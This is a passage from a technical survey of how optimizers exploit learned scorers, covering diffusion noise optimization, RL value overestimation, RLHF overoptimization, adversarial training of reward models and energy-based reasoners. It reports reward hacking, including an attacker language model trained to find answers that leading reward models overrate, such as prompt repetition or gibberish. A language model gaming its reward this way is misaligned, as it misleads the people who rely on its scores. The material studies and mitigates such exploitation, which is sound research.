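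Some of the original failures may not have been exploitation. AlphaFold was trained to predict structure, not solubility, so an insoluble protein doesn't show that the score was wrong about what it was trained to estimate. A design that fails to fold as predicted is a clearer case of exploitation.

The problem also varies between networks. *ESMFold Hallucinates Native-Like Protein Sequences* reports that inverting ESMFold, a structure predictor that includes a language model trained on protein sequences, gives more natural sequences than inverting AlphaFold. These sequences are also more likely to express, meaning that cells can produce them, but they express less reliably than sequences from ProteinMPNN. *An improved model for prediction of de novo designed proteins* describes a workflow that has become common, which is to generate a backbone first and then use a separate network for the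 sequence. *AlphaDesign* calls this sequence redesign step crucial for designing proteins with AlphaFold.

ProteinMPNN has its own failures, which come from its training data. In *Computational design of soluble and functional membrane protein analogues*, Goverde, Pacesa and colleagues (2024) set out to design soluble versions of proteins that normally sit in cell membranes, where a water-repelling surface is useful. None of the sequences from the AlphaFold search were soluble, although they had few water-repelling amino acids on the surface. The standard ProteinMPNN put those amino acids back, probably because the shapes resembled membrane proteins from its training set. Instructing it to favour water-attracting amino acids helped only slightly. After the team retrained it on soluble proteins alone, 10 of 13 designs for one type of membrane protein and 13 of 15 for another were soluble.

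## The same reward model optimized per input or trained into a network

ProteinMPNN and the puzzle refiners learned from known solutions, so their training gave them no separate scorer to exploit. They are also amortized networks, which makes it hard to tell how much amortization itself contributes. Measuring that requires pairs of systems that use the same kind of scorer, where one searches for a high score on each input and the other is trained to produce high-scoring outputs directly. Such pairs exist for image generators, simulated robots and language models, although none is perfectly matched.

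### Optimizing an image generator's starting noise

*Noise optimization* keeps a diffusion model's weights fixed and searches for starting noise z whose picture gets a high reward:

z ← z + α · ∇_z r(G(z, c), c)

Here c is the prompt, G the whole sampling process, r the reward model and α the step size. Each step generates a complete image, scores it and backpropagates the score through the sampler to the noise. The search can therefore reach noise that best-of-N would almost never draw.

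Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, tested a method of this kind, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 steps per picture. In one example, the prompt described a fly and the reward was Aesthetic Score, a network that rates visual appeal. The optimized picture scored high but didn't show a fly. With a reward for darkness, DNO produced almost completely black pictures, and a white cat included in the prompt disappeared.

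Both failures arise at least partly because the reward leaves out something the user wants, so neither is purely a learned error. Aesthetic Score doesn't directly measure whether a picture fits its prompt. The darkness reward measures only how dark a picture is, so it correctly gives a black picture a high score, even though the user wants more than darkness.

Zhai and colleagues also compared DNO with DDPO and D3PO, which fine-tune the generator's weights and then need no search. The next table gives averages over 45 animal prompts with Aesthetic Score as the reward. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the method's picture to one from the unmodified model:

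| Method | Search happens | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50 | Per picture | 6.11 | 24.1 | 55.6% |
| DNO | Per picture | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42.2% |
| DDPO | In training | 5.62 | 24.9 | 51.1% |
| D3PO | In training | 6.03 | 23.3 | 53.3% |
| MIRA | Per picture | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60.0% |

The unmodified model averaged 5.37 on Aesthetic Score. DNO raised this by 3.7 points, but GPT-4o chose the unmodified model's pictures in most comparisons. The fine-tuned generators gained at most 0.7 points, and GPT-4o chose their pictures about as often as the unmodified model's.

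This may be because the fine-tuned generators were optimized less, rather than because amortization protects against exploitation. D3PO matched its prompts almost as poorly as DNO did. On the darkness reward it reached 0.98, close to DNO's 1.04 and far above best-of-50's 0.35, so when a score is easy to raise, fine-tuning can raise it nearly as far as a gradient search can.

### Keeping the picture close to the original

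DNO already penalizes unusual noise. Zhai and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because a sampler can turn two nearly identical noises into very different pictures. They prove the point for a toy sampler that works on a single number. Each step multiplies the number by θ and adds fresh noise with variance σ². If θ is greater than 1 and there are many steps, two starting values a distance Δ apart lead to output distributions with a KL divergence of about

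KL ≈ (θ² − 1) · Δ² / (2σ²)

With Δ = 0.1 and σ = 1, this is 0.015 nats for θ = 2 but 2 nats for θ = 20. A limit on Δ therefore gives a limit on the change in the output only if we also know how strongly the sampler amplifies differences.

Their own method, MIRA, penalizes changes in the picture instead of changes in the noise. The exact KL divergence is too hard to compute for images, so MIRA minimizes a substitute:

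−r(x, c) + β · (S₀ − S)

S is the sum of the squared lengths of the diffusion model's gradient over all sampling steps, weighted by the noise level. S₀ is the same sum for the original noise. With this penalty, the white cat stays visible even when the reward favors darkness.

In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's 80% of the time with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only 56% of the time with the larger Stable Diffusion XL. MIRA's pictures also stayed closer to 900 ordinary pictures from the model, with a distance of 0.063 on a measure called CMMD, compared with 0.281 for DNO. CMMD is better evidence than Zhai and colleagues' other measure of drift, because that measure is the same penalty that MIRA minimizes, which gives MIRA an advantage.

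MIRA avoids exploitation partly by optimizing less. Best-of-50 reached a higher Aesthetic Score than MIRA in a third of the time. When both methods had equal time, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's picture for 24 of 45 prompts (53%). Zhai and colleagues note that stopping the search early also gives pictures that fit the prompt better but score lower.

*Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) splits the starting noise into coarse and fine patterns, keeps the fine ones fixed and searches only over the coarse ones, which make up 1/256 of the values. The search uses the cross-entropy method, as many planners do, and needs no gradients. It scores 200 pictures in batches of ten.

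Restricting the search to low frequencies loses little because fine patterns in the starting noise largely don't affect a diffusion model's output. Ye and colleagues derive that the effect of a change falls as a power of its frequency. With the exponent they measured for Stable Diffusion XL, doubling the frequency weakens the effect by about 36%. On this model, their method raised the average Aesthetic Score from 5.22 to 6.55, compared with 6.35 for best-of-200. In a separate test, it reached 6.49 with the restriction and 5.96 when it searched all frequencies.

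They argue that the restriction also prevents exploitation, because DNO inflates scores through fine patterns that people barely notice. To check this, they optimized pictures for each of five rewards in turn and scored them with the other four. Their method generally beat other methods on those four too, so its gains don't come only from one reward model's particular errors. But several of the five rewards are built on CLIP and may share CLIP's errors. A search over coarse patterns could still turn a picture black or oversaturate it, because overall brightness and colour are coarse patterns.

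### Training a network to supply the noise

Noise optimization can take minutes per picture. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, train a network f to do the same job in one pass. It reads the starting noise and the prompt and outputs a correction. A frozen one-step generator g then makes a picture from the corrected noise. Training minimizes

E[ ½‖f(z)‖² − r(g(z + f(z))) ]

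over random noises z and about 70,000 prompts. This is objective-based training against a learned scorer, so the network could learn to exploit the reward. The reward combines four models that rate pictures for human preference or fit to the prompt.

Eyring and colleagues compared the network with ReNO, which takes 50 gradient steps on the noise of each picture, and with fine-tuning the generator itself. All of them used the same four reward models. The test was GenEval, in which an object detector checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. None of the methods optimized for GenEval, so it gives a fairly independent measure of quality. These are the results for SANA-Sprint, a small, fast generator:

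| Method | Search happens | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | Never | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuned generator | In training | 0.67 |
| Noise hypernetwork | In training | 0.75 |
| Best-of-50 | Per picture | 0.79 |
| ReNO | Per picture | 0.81 |

The two per-picture searches did best, but they took 15 and 30 seconds per picture, compared with 0.3 seconds for the hypernetwork. Direct fine-tuning made the generator worse. The drop was larger with four sampling steps, from 0.73 to 0.62. The fine-tuned generator's pictures contained obvious artifacts that raised the reward. So here a system that runs no search at inference exploited its reward models more than an explicit gradient search did.

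A simpler experiment rewarded redness, measured as a picture's red value minus the average of its green and blue values. With an ordinary learning rate, the fine-tuned generator collapsed within a few training steps and made pure red images, so Eyring and colleagues had to lower the rate to get a useful comparison. The hypernetwork also made pictures redder, but they still matched the prompts. Training used 30 prompts and the evaluation used four new ones, such as "a photo of a parrot", so the fine-tuned generator's loss of quality carried over to prompts it hadn't trained on.

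Training the hypernetwork differs from fine-tuning the generator because the generator stays frozen and the loss penalizes large corrections. The experiments don't show how much each difference contributes.

### Why the two accounts of noise don't conflict

Eyring and colleagues justify their penalty with the data-processing inequality. By this inequality, passing two distributions through the same function can't increase the KL divergence between them, so if the corrected noises as a group stay close to ordinary noise, the pictures as a group stay at least as close to ordinary pictures. This seems to contradict Zhai and colleagues' finding that small changes in noise can produce large changes in pictures.

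One of the two results concerns the distribution of pictures and the other concerns individual pictures. Suppose the network adds the same vector of length 1 to every noise. This moves the distribution of noises by exactly half a nat, so the distribution of pictures moves by at most half a nat. Every individual picture may still look completely different, because the generator can turn the shifted noise into another ordinary picture.

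The inequality is no use for a single optimized noise, because the KL divergence of a single point from a continuous distribution is infinite. Amortization helps here because a network that corrects all noises has a distribution of outputs, which training can keep close to the original distribution. Searching separately for each picture gives a distribution only when many searches are considered together.

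The protection is only approximate, however. The penalty ½‖f(z)‖² leaves out part of the KL divergence, and this part can be as large as

d · (−log(1 − L) − L)

where d is the number of noise values and L is the largest factor by which f stretches the distance between two noises. For d = 10,000, the limit is half a nat if L is 0.01 but 54 nats if L is 0.1. Training doesn't enforce any value of L. Even a small KL divergence leaves room for exploitation if the reward model greatly overrates some rare pictures.

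### Exploitation that recurs in every picture

Fine-tuning can build exploitation of a reward model into the generator's weights. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) fine-tuned diffusion models with reinforcement learning. With rewards based on human preferences, the models settled into recurring styles, colours and layouts that the reward model favours.

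When GenEval itself was the reward, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score rose from 0.20 to 0.98, but the pictures often had plain or missing backgrounds. GenEval checks only the requested objects, so this loss of quality doesn't affect the score. GenEval was therefore a useful test for the hypernetwork only because nobody had optimized for it.

A KL penalty that kept the model close to its original version slowed the rise in reward. But at similar rewards, Liang and colleagues found the same faults in the pictures with and without the penalty. Training on GenEval together with a human-preference reward gave richer scenes and delayed the problem, though shortcuts could still dominate after enough training.

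One can also easily turn the search trained into their system back into a separate search for each picture. During training, a second network learns to predict the final reward from a half-finished picture. At inference, the sampler can follow that network's gradient, much as in classifier guidance.

### A policy that reads the scorer's gradients

In reinforcement learning for simulated robots, a *value network* estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given state, and a *policy* selects actions with high estimates. The value network is thus the scorer, and an ordinary policy amortizes the search for high-scoring actions by learning to output them in one pass instead of searching anew for each state.

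Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, compared such a policy with a refiner. Let λ stand for the mean and spread of the distribution from which the robot draws its action. The refiner starts from a default λ and updates it five times:

λ ← f(s, λ, ∇_λ J)

where s is the state and J is the estimated value of the actions plus a bonus for randomness. Unlike the puzzle refiners, this network reads the gradient of a separate scorer at every pass. Training determines how it uses that gradient, and it needs about a tenth as many steps as an ordinary gradient optimizer or the cross-entropy method. In Amos's terms it is semi-amortized.

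Exploitation can compound in this setting. The value network learns from targets that add the reward just received to its own estimate of the value of the policy's next action. If the policy picks an action whose value the network overestimates, the error enters the next target. A policy that searches better finds more of these actions.

A common remedy is to train two value networks and use a cautious combination of their estimates as the target:

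mean − β · (standard deviation)

If the networks estimate 10 and 14, the mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 2. The default, β = 1, gives a target of 10, the lower estimate. With β = 2.5, the target is 7. Actions on which the two networks disagree therefore become less attractive.

With β = 1, the refiner's value network overestimated more than the one-pass policy's, and the refiner's policy changed faster during training. Raising β to 2.5 reduced both. Marino and colleagues measured the overestimation on 100 randomly chosen state-action pairs by comparing the network's estimates with what followed in the simulator. Neither policy had chosen those actions, so the result shows that the errors had spread through the value network in training, but not how much the network overrated either policy's own actions.

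With a more cautious scorer (β = 1.5 for one simulated robot and 2.5 for the others), the refiner's stronger search matched or beat the one-pass policy on every task. The one-pass policy kept β = 1 because higher values didn't help it. Too much caution can also hurt, as on the first robot, where β = 2.5 gave worse results than 1.5.

The refiner could also switch to a new scorer without retraining. Marino and colleagues trained it with one kind of value estimate and then gave it another, based on a learned world model, and it immediately performed as well as an agent trained with the new one. A one-pass policy must be retrained to use a new scorer. The refiner's flexibility is also a risk, because it will follow a new scorer just as readily where the scorer is wrong.

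### Reinforcement learning and best-of-N on language models

Besides best-of-N, Gao and colleagues tried reinforcement learning against the same reward models. It changes the language model's weights to raise the reward model's score, and afterwards the language model answers without consulting the reward model. The gold score then followed a different curve:

R = d · (α − β · log d), where d = √KL

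This curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α were 0.5 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at a KL divergence of about 20 nats, with a gain of 0.9 standard deviations. Best-of-N would need more than a billion samples to reach the same divergence.

At equal KL divergence, reinforcement learning improved the answers less than best-of-N and also overoptimized less. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, so this may not mean that amortization protects against overoptimization. Best-of-N changes the distribution of answers only by favouring high scores, whereas training also changes it in ways unrelated to the score. Suppose a model learns to open every answer with a phrase that it used to produce once in 1,000 answers, and nothing else changes. Its KL divergence is 6.9 nats, more than the 5.9 of best-of-1,000, although its answers are no better or worse.

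When Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning and best-of-N at equal reward-model scores, the results looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between the reward model's score and the gold score early on, but it later reached a higher peak gold score, so neither method was safer throughout.

Gao and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. The reward model's score rose further for a given KL divergence, but the gold score didn't, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. Liang and colleagues found a similar result for diffusion models.

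*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites experiments in which best-of-N often achieved better win rates than reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence, a basis for comparison that Gao and colleagues distrust. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites a proof that, under certain conditions, best-of-N and reinforcement learning with a KL constraint become equivalent in the limit. Where that holds, they must also exploit the same errors to the same degree. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review, warns that using the reward model only to choose among samples can worsen exploitation.

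Best-of-N and reinforcement learning need different things from a reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but in reinforcement learning it can do worse than a less accurate one. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, whereas training also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a reward model ranks perfectly but gives all common answers nearly the same score, the language model learns very slowly from it.

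### What moving the search into training changes

When a reward model is used to train a network, the optimization ends before anyone uses the system. Developers can look at sample outputs and stop training when quality starts to fall, as Liang and colleagues recommend. Per-input optimization starts again with every prompt, so its worst result may come on a prompt that nobody tested. It is easier to correct, though, because developers can shorten it or switch it off without retraining.

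Training also limits how far the search can go for any one input, because all inputs share the same weights. Suppose that on every prompt the reward model's error rises in one common direction and in an equally strong second direction that is random for each prompt. A per-input search can follow both, but a single correction shared by n prompts can follow only the average direction, in which the random parts shrink to 1/√n of their original strength. For 70,000 prompts, that is about 0.4%. A real network can vary its output with the prompt, so it can learn some prompt-specific errors, but only those that follow a pattern.

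The same averaging also removes real improvements. On SANA-Sprint, the hypernetwork raised the GenEval score by 0.05, while ReNO raised it by 0.11. ReNO's gain was probably larger in part because it could optimize for each image separately.

The errors that remain after averaging are those that raise the score on most inputs, such as a favoured style, a missing background or too much red. The trained network repeats them in nearly all its outputs. This makes them easier to notice than the varied failures of a per-input search, but it also lets one error in the scorer affect every user.

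Training the optimization into a network doesn't correct the reward model or remove the incentive to exploit it. DNO, which searches separately for each picture, and direct fine-tuning, which does no search at inference, both produced high-scoring pictures that were worse than the originals. ReNO and the noise hypernetwork both improved on the original generator. Both use a frozen one-step generator, a penalty on unusual noise, and a reward that combines four models. DNO also had a frozen generator and a penalty on its noise, but it optimized a single reward at a time, which may be why it did so much worse.

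## Training the scorer on what its optimizer finds

Fine-tuning a generator against a reward model does not fix the reward model's errors. To correct them, one can search for inputs that the reward model scores wrongly and train it further on those inputs. Another version of this idea makes the search part of the network, so training depends on the answer the search returns.

### The min-max objective

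Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training examples. *Adversarial training* minimizes the loss on the worst nearby version of each example:

min over φ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(y + δ; φ) ]

Here φ stands for the scorer's weights, y for a training input and δ for a change to y no larger than ε. The inner maximization is a short search, usually a few gradient steps, repeated for every batch with the current weights. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights so that the scorer is right on the changed inputs too.

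The earlier linear scorer for pictures of 10,000 pixels shows how this affects the gradient. Changing every pixel by 0.05 in the worst direction moves its score by 5. If the scorer gives a photograph of a cat log-odds of 2.5, the ordinary loss is log(1 + e^−2.5), or 0.08. The worst change takes the log-odds to −2.5, where the loss is 2.58. In general the worst change lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by ε · Σ|wᵢ|, so a weight now adds to the loss unless it helps enough with classification. Even the weights on a border that is always black in training, which ordinary training never adjusts, now add to the loss.

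A similar argument applies to deep networks. An ordinary classifier's input gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss. Kawar and colleagues point out that this is no longer true under adversarial training, because the attack uses those gradients and the loss depends on the attack.

### Classifiers with legible gradients

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) produced recognizable pictures by running gradient ascent on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, without a frequency penalty or an image generator. Each search started from a random draw from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the target class and had to stay within a fixed distance of that start.

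On ImageNet, the pictures made by ascent on the adversarially trained classifier had an Inception score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 332 for real photographs. But their FID was 36.0, far worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that the pictures are essentially adversarial inputs, which tend to affect other classifiers too, including the one that computes the Inception score. Adversarial training had made it easier for people to recognize what raises the classifier's score, but the highest-scoring pictures still weren't realistic. It also doesn't stop a classifier from using the wrong cue. In one of their tests with horses and zebras, ascent changed the background instead of the animal.

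Kawar and colleagues trained a classifier in this way on noisy pictures and used it to guide a diffusion model. FID improved slightly, from 2.97 with the ordinary noise-trained classifier to 2.85. The share of generated pictures that resembled real ones rose from 0.78 to 0.82, but the share of real pictures that the generated ones covered fell from 0.59 to 0.56. Raters also compared 200 pairs of pictures, one from each classifier. Among raters with a preference, the majority chose the new classifier's picture in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%.

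These gains are modest, and Ma and colleagues' improved ordinary classifiers lowered FID further without adversarial training.

### Lowering the score of designs that ascent reaches

Adversarial training of a classifier relies on knowing the right label for the changed input, as when a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a small change. But if gradient ascent moves a protein design far from every measured protein, nobody knows its true value without making the protein.

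Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2021, called Conservative Objective Models. It assumes that designs reached by ascent are probably overrated, and lowers their scores:

L = ½ · E_data[(s(y) − u(y))²] + α · (E_ascent[s(y)] − E_data[s(y)])

The first term fits the score s to the measured values u. The second lowers the average score of designs that ascent reaches and raises the average score of designs in the data.

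To see the effect, let p(y) be the share of the data at design y and q(y) the share of ascent runs that end there. If the network could set each score separately and q stayed fixed, the loss would be lowest at

s(y) = u(y) − α · (q(y)/p(y) − 1)

If ascent reaches a design as often as it occurs in the data, the design keeps its correct score. With α = 0.5, a design that ascent reaches 11 times as often as it occurs in the data scores 5 points too low. Where there are no data, nothing in the loss stops the score from falling. But q, the distribution of designs that ascent reaches, doesn't stay fixed. Once the score there has fallen far enough, ascent ends somewhere else, and the penalty then applies to the designs it reaches instead.

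The method reportedly found better designs than several earlier methods on problems including protein sequences, robot bodies and superconducting materials. But the penalty applies to real improvements as well as overrated designs, so a large α keeps the search close to known designs.

Energies have the opposite sign to scores, so the same penalty lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of other inputs. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) shows that the main methods for fitting an energy to data share this contrastive structure. The methods differ partly in where they get the other inputs, and Conservative Objective Models get them from the optimizer that will later use the scorer.

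### World models for gradient planners

A planner can also search by gradient descent, adjusting a sequence of actions to lower the predicted distance to the goal. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, found that this exploits the world model DINO-WM: in a maze task, the predicted distance fell but the distance in the simulator did not. The cross-entropy method (CEM) showed almost no gap between the two on that task, although Tian and colleagues found a large one on the Wall task.

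Agrawal and colleagues tried two remedies. The more direct one runs the planner, carries out its actions in the simulator and trains the world model on what really happened. The other, Adversarial World Modeling, needs no simulator. It takes recorded steps, changes the latent state z and the action a slightly in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and trains the model f to predict the original next state z′ anyway:

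min over φ of E[ max over δ_z, δ_a of ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a; φ) − z′‖² ]

The inner search is a single gradient step, and two or three steps brought no consistent improvement. These are the success rates over 50 episodes per task, with replanning after every action:

| Task | Original model, gradient search | Trained on the planner's trajectories, gradient search | Adversarially trained, gradient search | Original model, CEM |
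|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Adversarial training made gradient search match or beat CEM on these four tasks, in about a tenth of the time. Surprisingly, training on the planner's own mistakes didn't help on Push-T or Wall. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the shape of the predicted cost, which has many poor local minima, rather than a lack of data where the planner goes. Their plots of the cost for Push-T show that adversarial training smoothed it and widened the basin around the best plan, while training on the planner's mistakes barely changed it.

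The comparison somewhat favours adversarial training, which used 20,000 trajectories on Push-T and 2,000 on PointMaze, while the direct remedy used 6,000 and 500. On Wall, both used all 1,920 recorded trajectories, but adversarial training went through them twice.

Keeping the original next state as the target also trains the model to ignore small differences, even though a slightly different action leads to a slightly different state. This is harmless when the changes are small, but on Wall, large changes to the latent state considerably lowered success. The table pairs the corrected model only with gradient search, so it doesn't show whether CEM would benefit too.

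### Reward models

Text can't change by small amounts, so an attack on a reward model needs a different kind of search. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. It learns to write answers that the target reward model R₁ rates highly and a second reward model R₂ rates poorly, by maximizing

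R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y)

with λ between 8 and 12. An answer earns this reward only if R₁ rates it above the average answer of an ordinary model to the same prompt. The second reward model takes the place of a human judge.

The attack worked on three leading reward models. Human judges rated the higher-scoring answer worse in 100% of the sampled pairs for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the Llama model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the Nemotron-4 model to answers without punctuation.

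Bukharin and colleagues then used the attack to correct smaller reward models with 8 billion parameters. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an adversarial one, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attack stopped working.

In reinforcement learning against the corrected reward model, the language model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary one. In a test where a larger reward model supplied the true scores, the language model's best quality rose only a little, so the correction mostly delayed overoptimization. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, possibly because the adversarial answers resemble each other and the reward model overfits to them. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

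The attacker can't find errors that both reward models share. Bukharin and colleagues tested the corrected models with the same kind of attack and with reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how those models would hold up against a search over strings of tokens, like the one that found gibberish that scored above GPT-5's answers.

### Backpropagating through the search

In the second version of the idea, the network outputs an energy E, and its answer is whatever a fixed number of descent steps on E produces:

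yₖ₊₁ = yₖ − α · ∂E(x, yₖ; φ)/∂y

Training adjusts φ to lower the loss ℓ between the final draft y_K and the known solution. As with a refiner, the loss depends only on the result of the descent, and training uses no target energies for individual candidates.

Suppose there is just one step from a fixed start. The weights affect the answer only through the slope of the energy, so the gradient of the loss is

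dℓ/dφ = −α · (∂ℓ/∂y₁) · ∂²E/∂y∂φ

The last factor is a second derivative, which tells training how the slope at the current draft changes with the weights. With more steps, the weights also affect where each later step begins:

dyₖ₊₁/dφ = (I − α · ∂²E/∂y²) · dyₖ/dφ − α · ∂²E/∂y∂φ

A simple example is the energy ½(y − m)², whose only trainable weight is its minimum, m. With a step size of 0.5 and m = 7, a draft of 10 moves to 8.5, then 7.75, then 7.375. By the formula, the derivatives of these three drafts with respect to m are ½, ¾ and ⅞. If the right answer is 2 and the loss is the squared error after three steps, the gradient of the loss with respect to m is 2 × 5.375 × ⅞, or about 9.4. Training therefore lowers m towards 2.

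For a large network, the matrix ∂²E/∂y² would be too big to store. A Sudoku state with 256 numbers for each of 81 cells has about 20,700 entries, so the matrix would have about 430 million. Backpropagation needs only the product of this matrix with one vector v, which is the gradient of the single number v · ∂E/∂y. The computation grows in proportion to the size of the model, as in ordinary training, but each descent step still takes more computation than a refiner's update.

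### From structured prediction to language models

Belanger and McCallum introduced Structured Prediction Energy Networks in 2016 for answers with many interdependent parts, such as the set of tags for a document. The network assigns an energy to a whole set of tags. Each tag becomes a number between 0 and 1 so that gradient descent can search for a good set.

The 2016 training method belongs to the first version of the idea. For each example it searches for an answer that is badly wrong but has low energy, and then raises that answer's energy relative to the right one's. The loss is

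max(0, max over y of [Δ(y, y⋆) − E(x, y)] + E(x, y⋆))

where Δ measures how wrong y is. The weakness is that gradient descent may miss the worst answer, and training then has nothing to correct there. In 2017 Belanger, Yang and McCallum switched to backpropagating through the descent itself, and found this substantially more accurate. They applied it to removing noise from images and to labelling the roles of phrases in a sentence. The descent no longer has to find the lowest energy, as long as it ends at the right answer.

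*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to language models with up to 800 million parameters. To predict the next token, the model starts from a random distribution over its vocabulary and takes two or three descent steps. Training with more steps was unstable.

Training with a fixed number of steps can produce an energy whose minimum is in the wrong place. Suppose the right answer is 2 and training always takes one gradient step of size 0.5 from 10. The energy 2(y − 6)² has a slope of 16 at 10, so the step lands exactly on 2 and the loss is zero, although the minimum is at 6. A second step would return to 10, and a single step half as large would land on 6. Varying the step size, the number of steps or the starting point during training exposes this error.

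Gladstone and colleagues vary the step size and the number of steps. They also add noise to the drafts and keep a replay buffer of earlier drafts, so that some training runs continue where others stopped. To see which of these matter, they measured how much extra computation at inference lowered the model's perplexity on an unfamiliar bracket-matching task. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The last column combines extra steps with choosing the lowest-energy prediction from several:

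| Training | Improvement from more steps | Improvement from more steps and selection |
|---|---|---|
| All four techniques | 7.2% | 18.7% |
| Fixed step size | −1.5% | 0.2% |
| Fixed number of steps | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| No added noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| No replay buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |

Extra steps made the predictions slightly worse when the step size was fixed in training, as in the example. Without noise, extra steps helped more, but selection added nothing.

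These models have trouble when one input has many right answers. When they were trained to make pictures from captions, the pictures came out blurry, probably because training merges the basins around different pictures into one.

### Energy-Based Reasoners

Chen and colleagues applied unrolled descent to puzzles. Their model runs the descent on a latent state, which it decodes into an answer. It adds noise before each step and rescales the state afterwards. On Sudoku, training runs the descent in up to four segments of at most 21 steps and compares the last seven states of each segment with the solution. Gradients don't flow from one segment to the next.

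A second part of the loss concerns settling. Let r be the average relative size of the latest changes to the state. The model converts it to a number between 0 and 1,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(δ − r)/κ))

and training pushes p towards 1 if the answer is right and towards 0 if it is wrong. With the Sudoku settings, δ = 0.25 and κ = 0.05, a state that changes by 10% per step has p = 0.95. If its answer is wrong, this adds about 3 to the loss before weighting. Training thus discourages the wrong fixed points in which refiners get stuck. Without this term, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme fell from 99.0% to 45.3%.

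The final model has 1.8 million parameters and solves 99.4% of Sudoku-Extreme in a single run. Choosing the lowest-energy answer from five runs raises this to 99.9%. When Chen and colleagues replaced the energy gradient with a directly learned update and kept everything else the same, single-run accuracy fell from 99.0% to 60.1%. This is strong evidence that the energy helps within this design, but it doesn't show that refiners in general are so much worse, since the Tiny Recursive Model scores much higher than 60.1% with a different setup.

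For puzzles with several solutions, Chen and colleagues run two descents side by side during training, keep the one closer to a solution, and use the valid solution nearest to it as the target. On a puzzle about placing queens on an 8-by-8 chessboard, running two descents raised single-run accuracy from 65% to 72%, and choosing the nearest solution raised it to 100%.

### Why descent rarely exploits these energies

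Unlike ordinary scorer training, unrolled training uses states that the search produces. If descent ends at a wrong answer with low energy, the loss is high, and its gradient changes the slopes that led there. Gladstone and colleagues compare this to a generative adversarial network, in which a generator is trained to produce outputs that a discriminator classifies as real. Here one network has both roles, since it rates a candidate in the forward pass and improves it in the backward pass.

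This protection covers only the places that the optimizer reaches in training. In the toy scorer with a real peak at 2 and a false one at 8, ascent always ends at 2 if every training run starts between 0 and 4, so the loss is zero and the false peak remains. If some runs start between 5 and 10, they end at 8 with a squared error of 36, and training removes the false peak. Random starts, added noise and parallel optimization runs all help because they make training visit more of the landscape.

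Training doesn't always remove even the errors that descent can reach. In an early version of Chen and colleagues' energy for mazes, each cell on a path contributed a negative amount, so longer detours could have lower energy than the shortest route. If each cell contributed −0.1, for example, ten extra cells would lower the energy by 1. They fixed this by changing the architecture so that no cell's contribution can be negative.

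### Changing the search after training

Both groups tested longer descents. Chen and colleagues' model takes at most 78 steps on a Sudoku puzzle in training. At inference, accuracy in a single run kept rising far beyond that:

| Segments | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 168 | 92.0% |
| 16 | 336 | 96.8% |
| 32 | 672 | 98.7% |
| 64 | 1,344 | 99.4% |

On Wall, by contrast, CEM's plans got worse after about 11 iterations. Some of the gain on Sudoku may come from the noise, which gives a stuck run more chances to escape. Most puzzles don't need the extra steps. When each run stopped as soon as the energy's slope was small, runs averaged 5.6 segments with no loss of accuracy.

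The evidence on step size is weaker. Chen and colleagues varied it between 200 and 250 in training and used 250 at inference. Fixing it in training lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, so varying it helps, but they report no results with a step size outside that range. At inference, the descent always starts from random noise, which was also a starting point in training. Nobody in these studies tested other starting points, such as a plausible wrong solution.

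Choosing the lowest-energy answer from several runs is best-of-N with the energy as scorer. For Chen and colleagues' model, it helped wherever single runs still made mistakes. On Sudoku, accuracy rose from 99.41% with one run to 99.85% with three, 99.90% with five and 99.92% with eight. On the 10-by-10 queens puzzle, it rose from 99.51% with one run to 99.99% with 20. On mazes, five runs added about one percentage point, from 87.4% to 88.3%. These values of N are small, and every candidate came from the same descent procedure used to train the energy.

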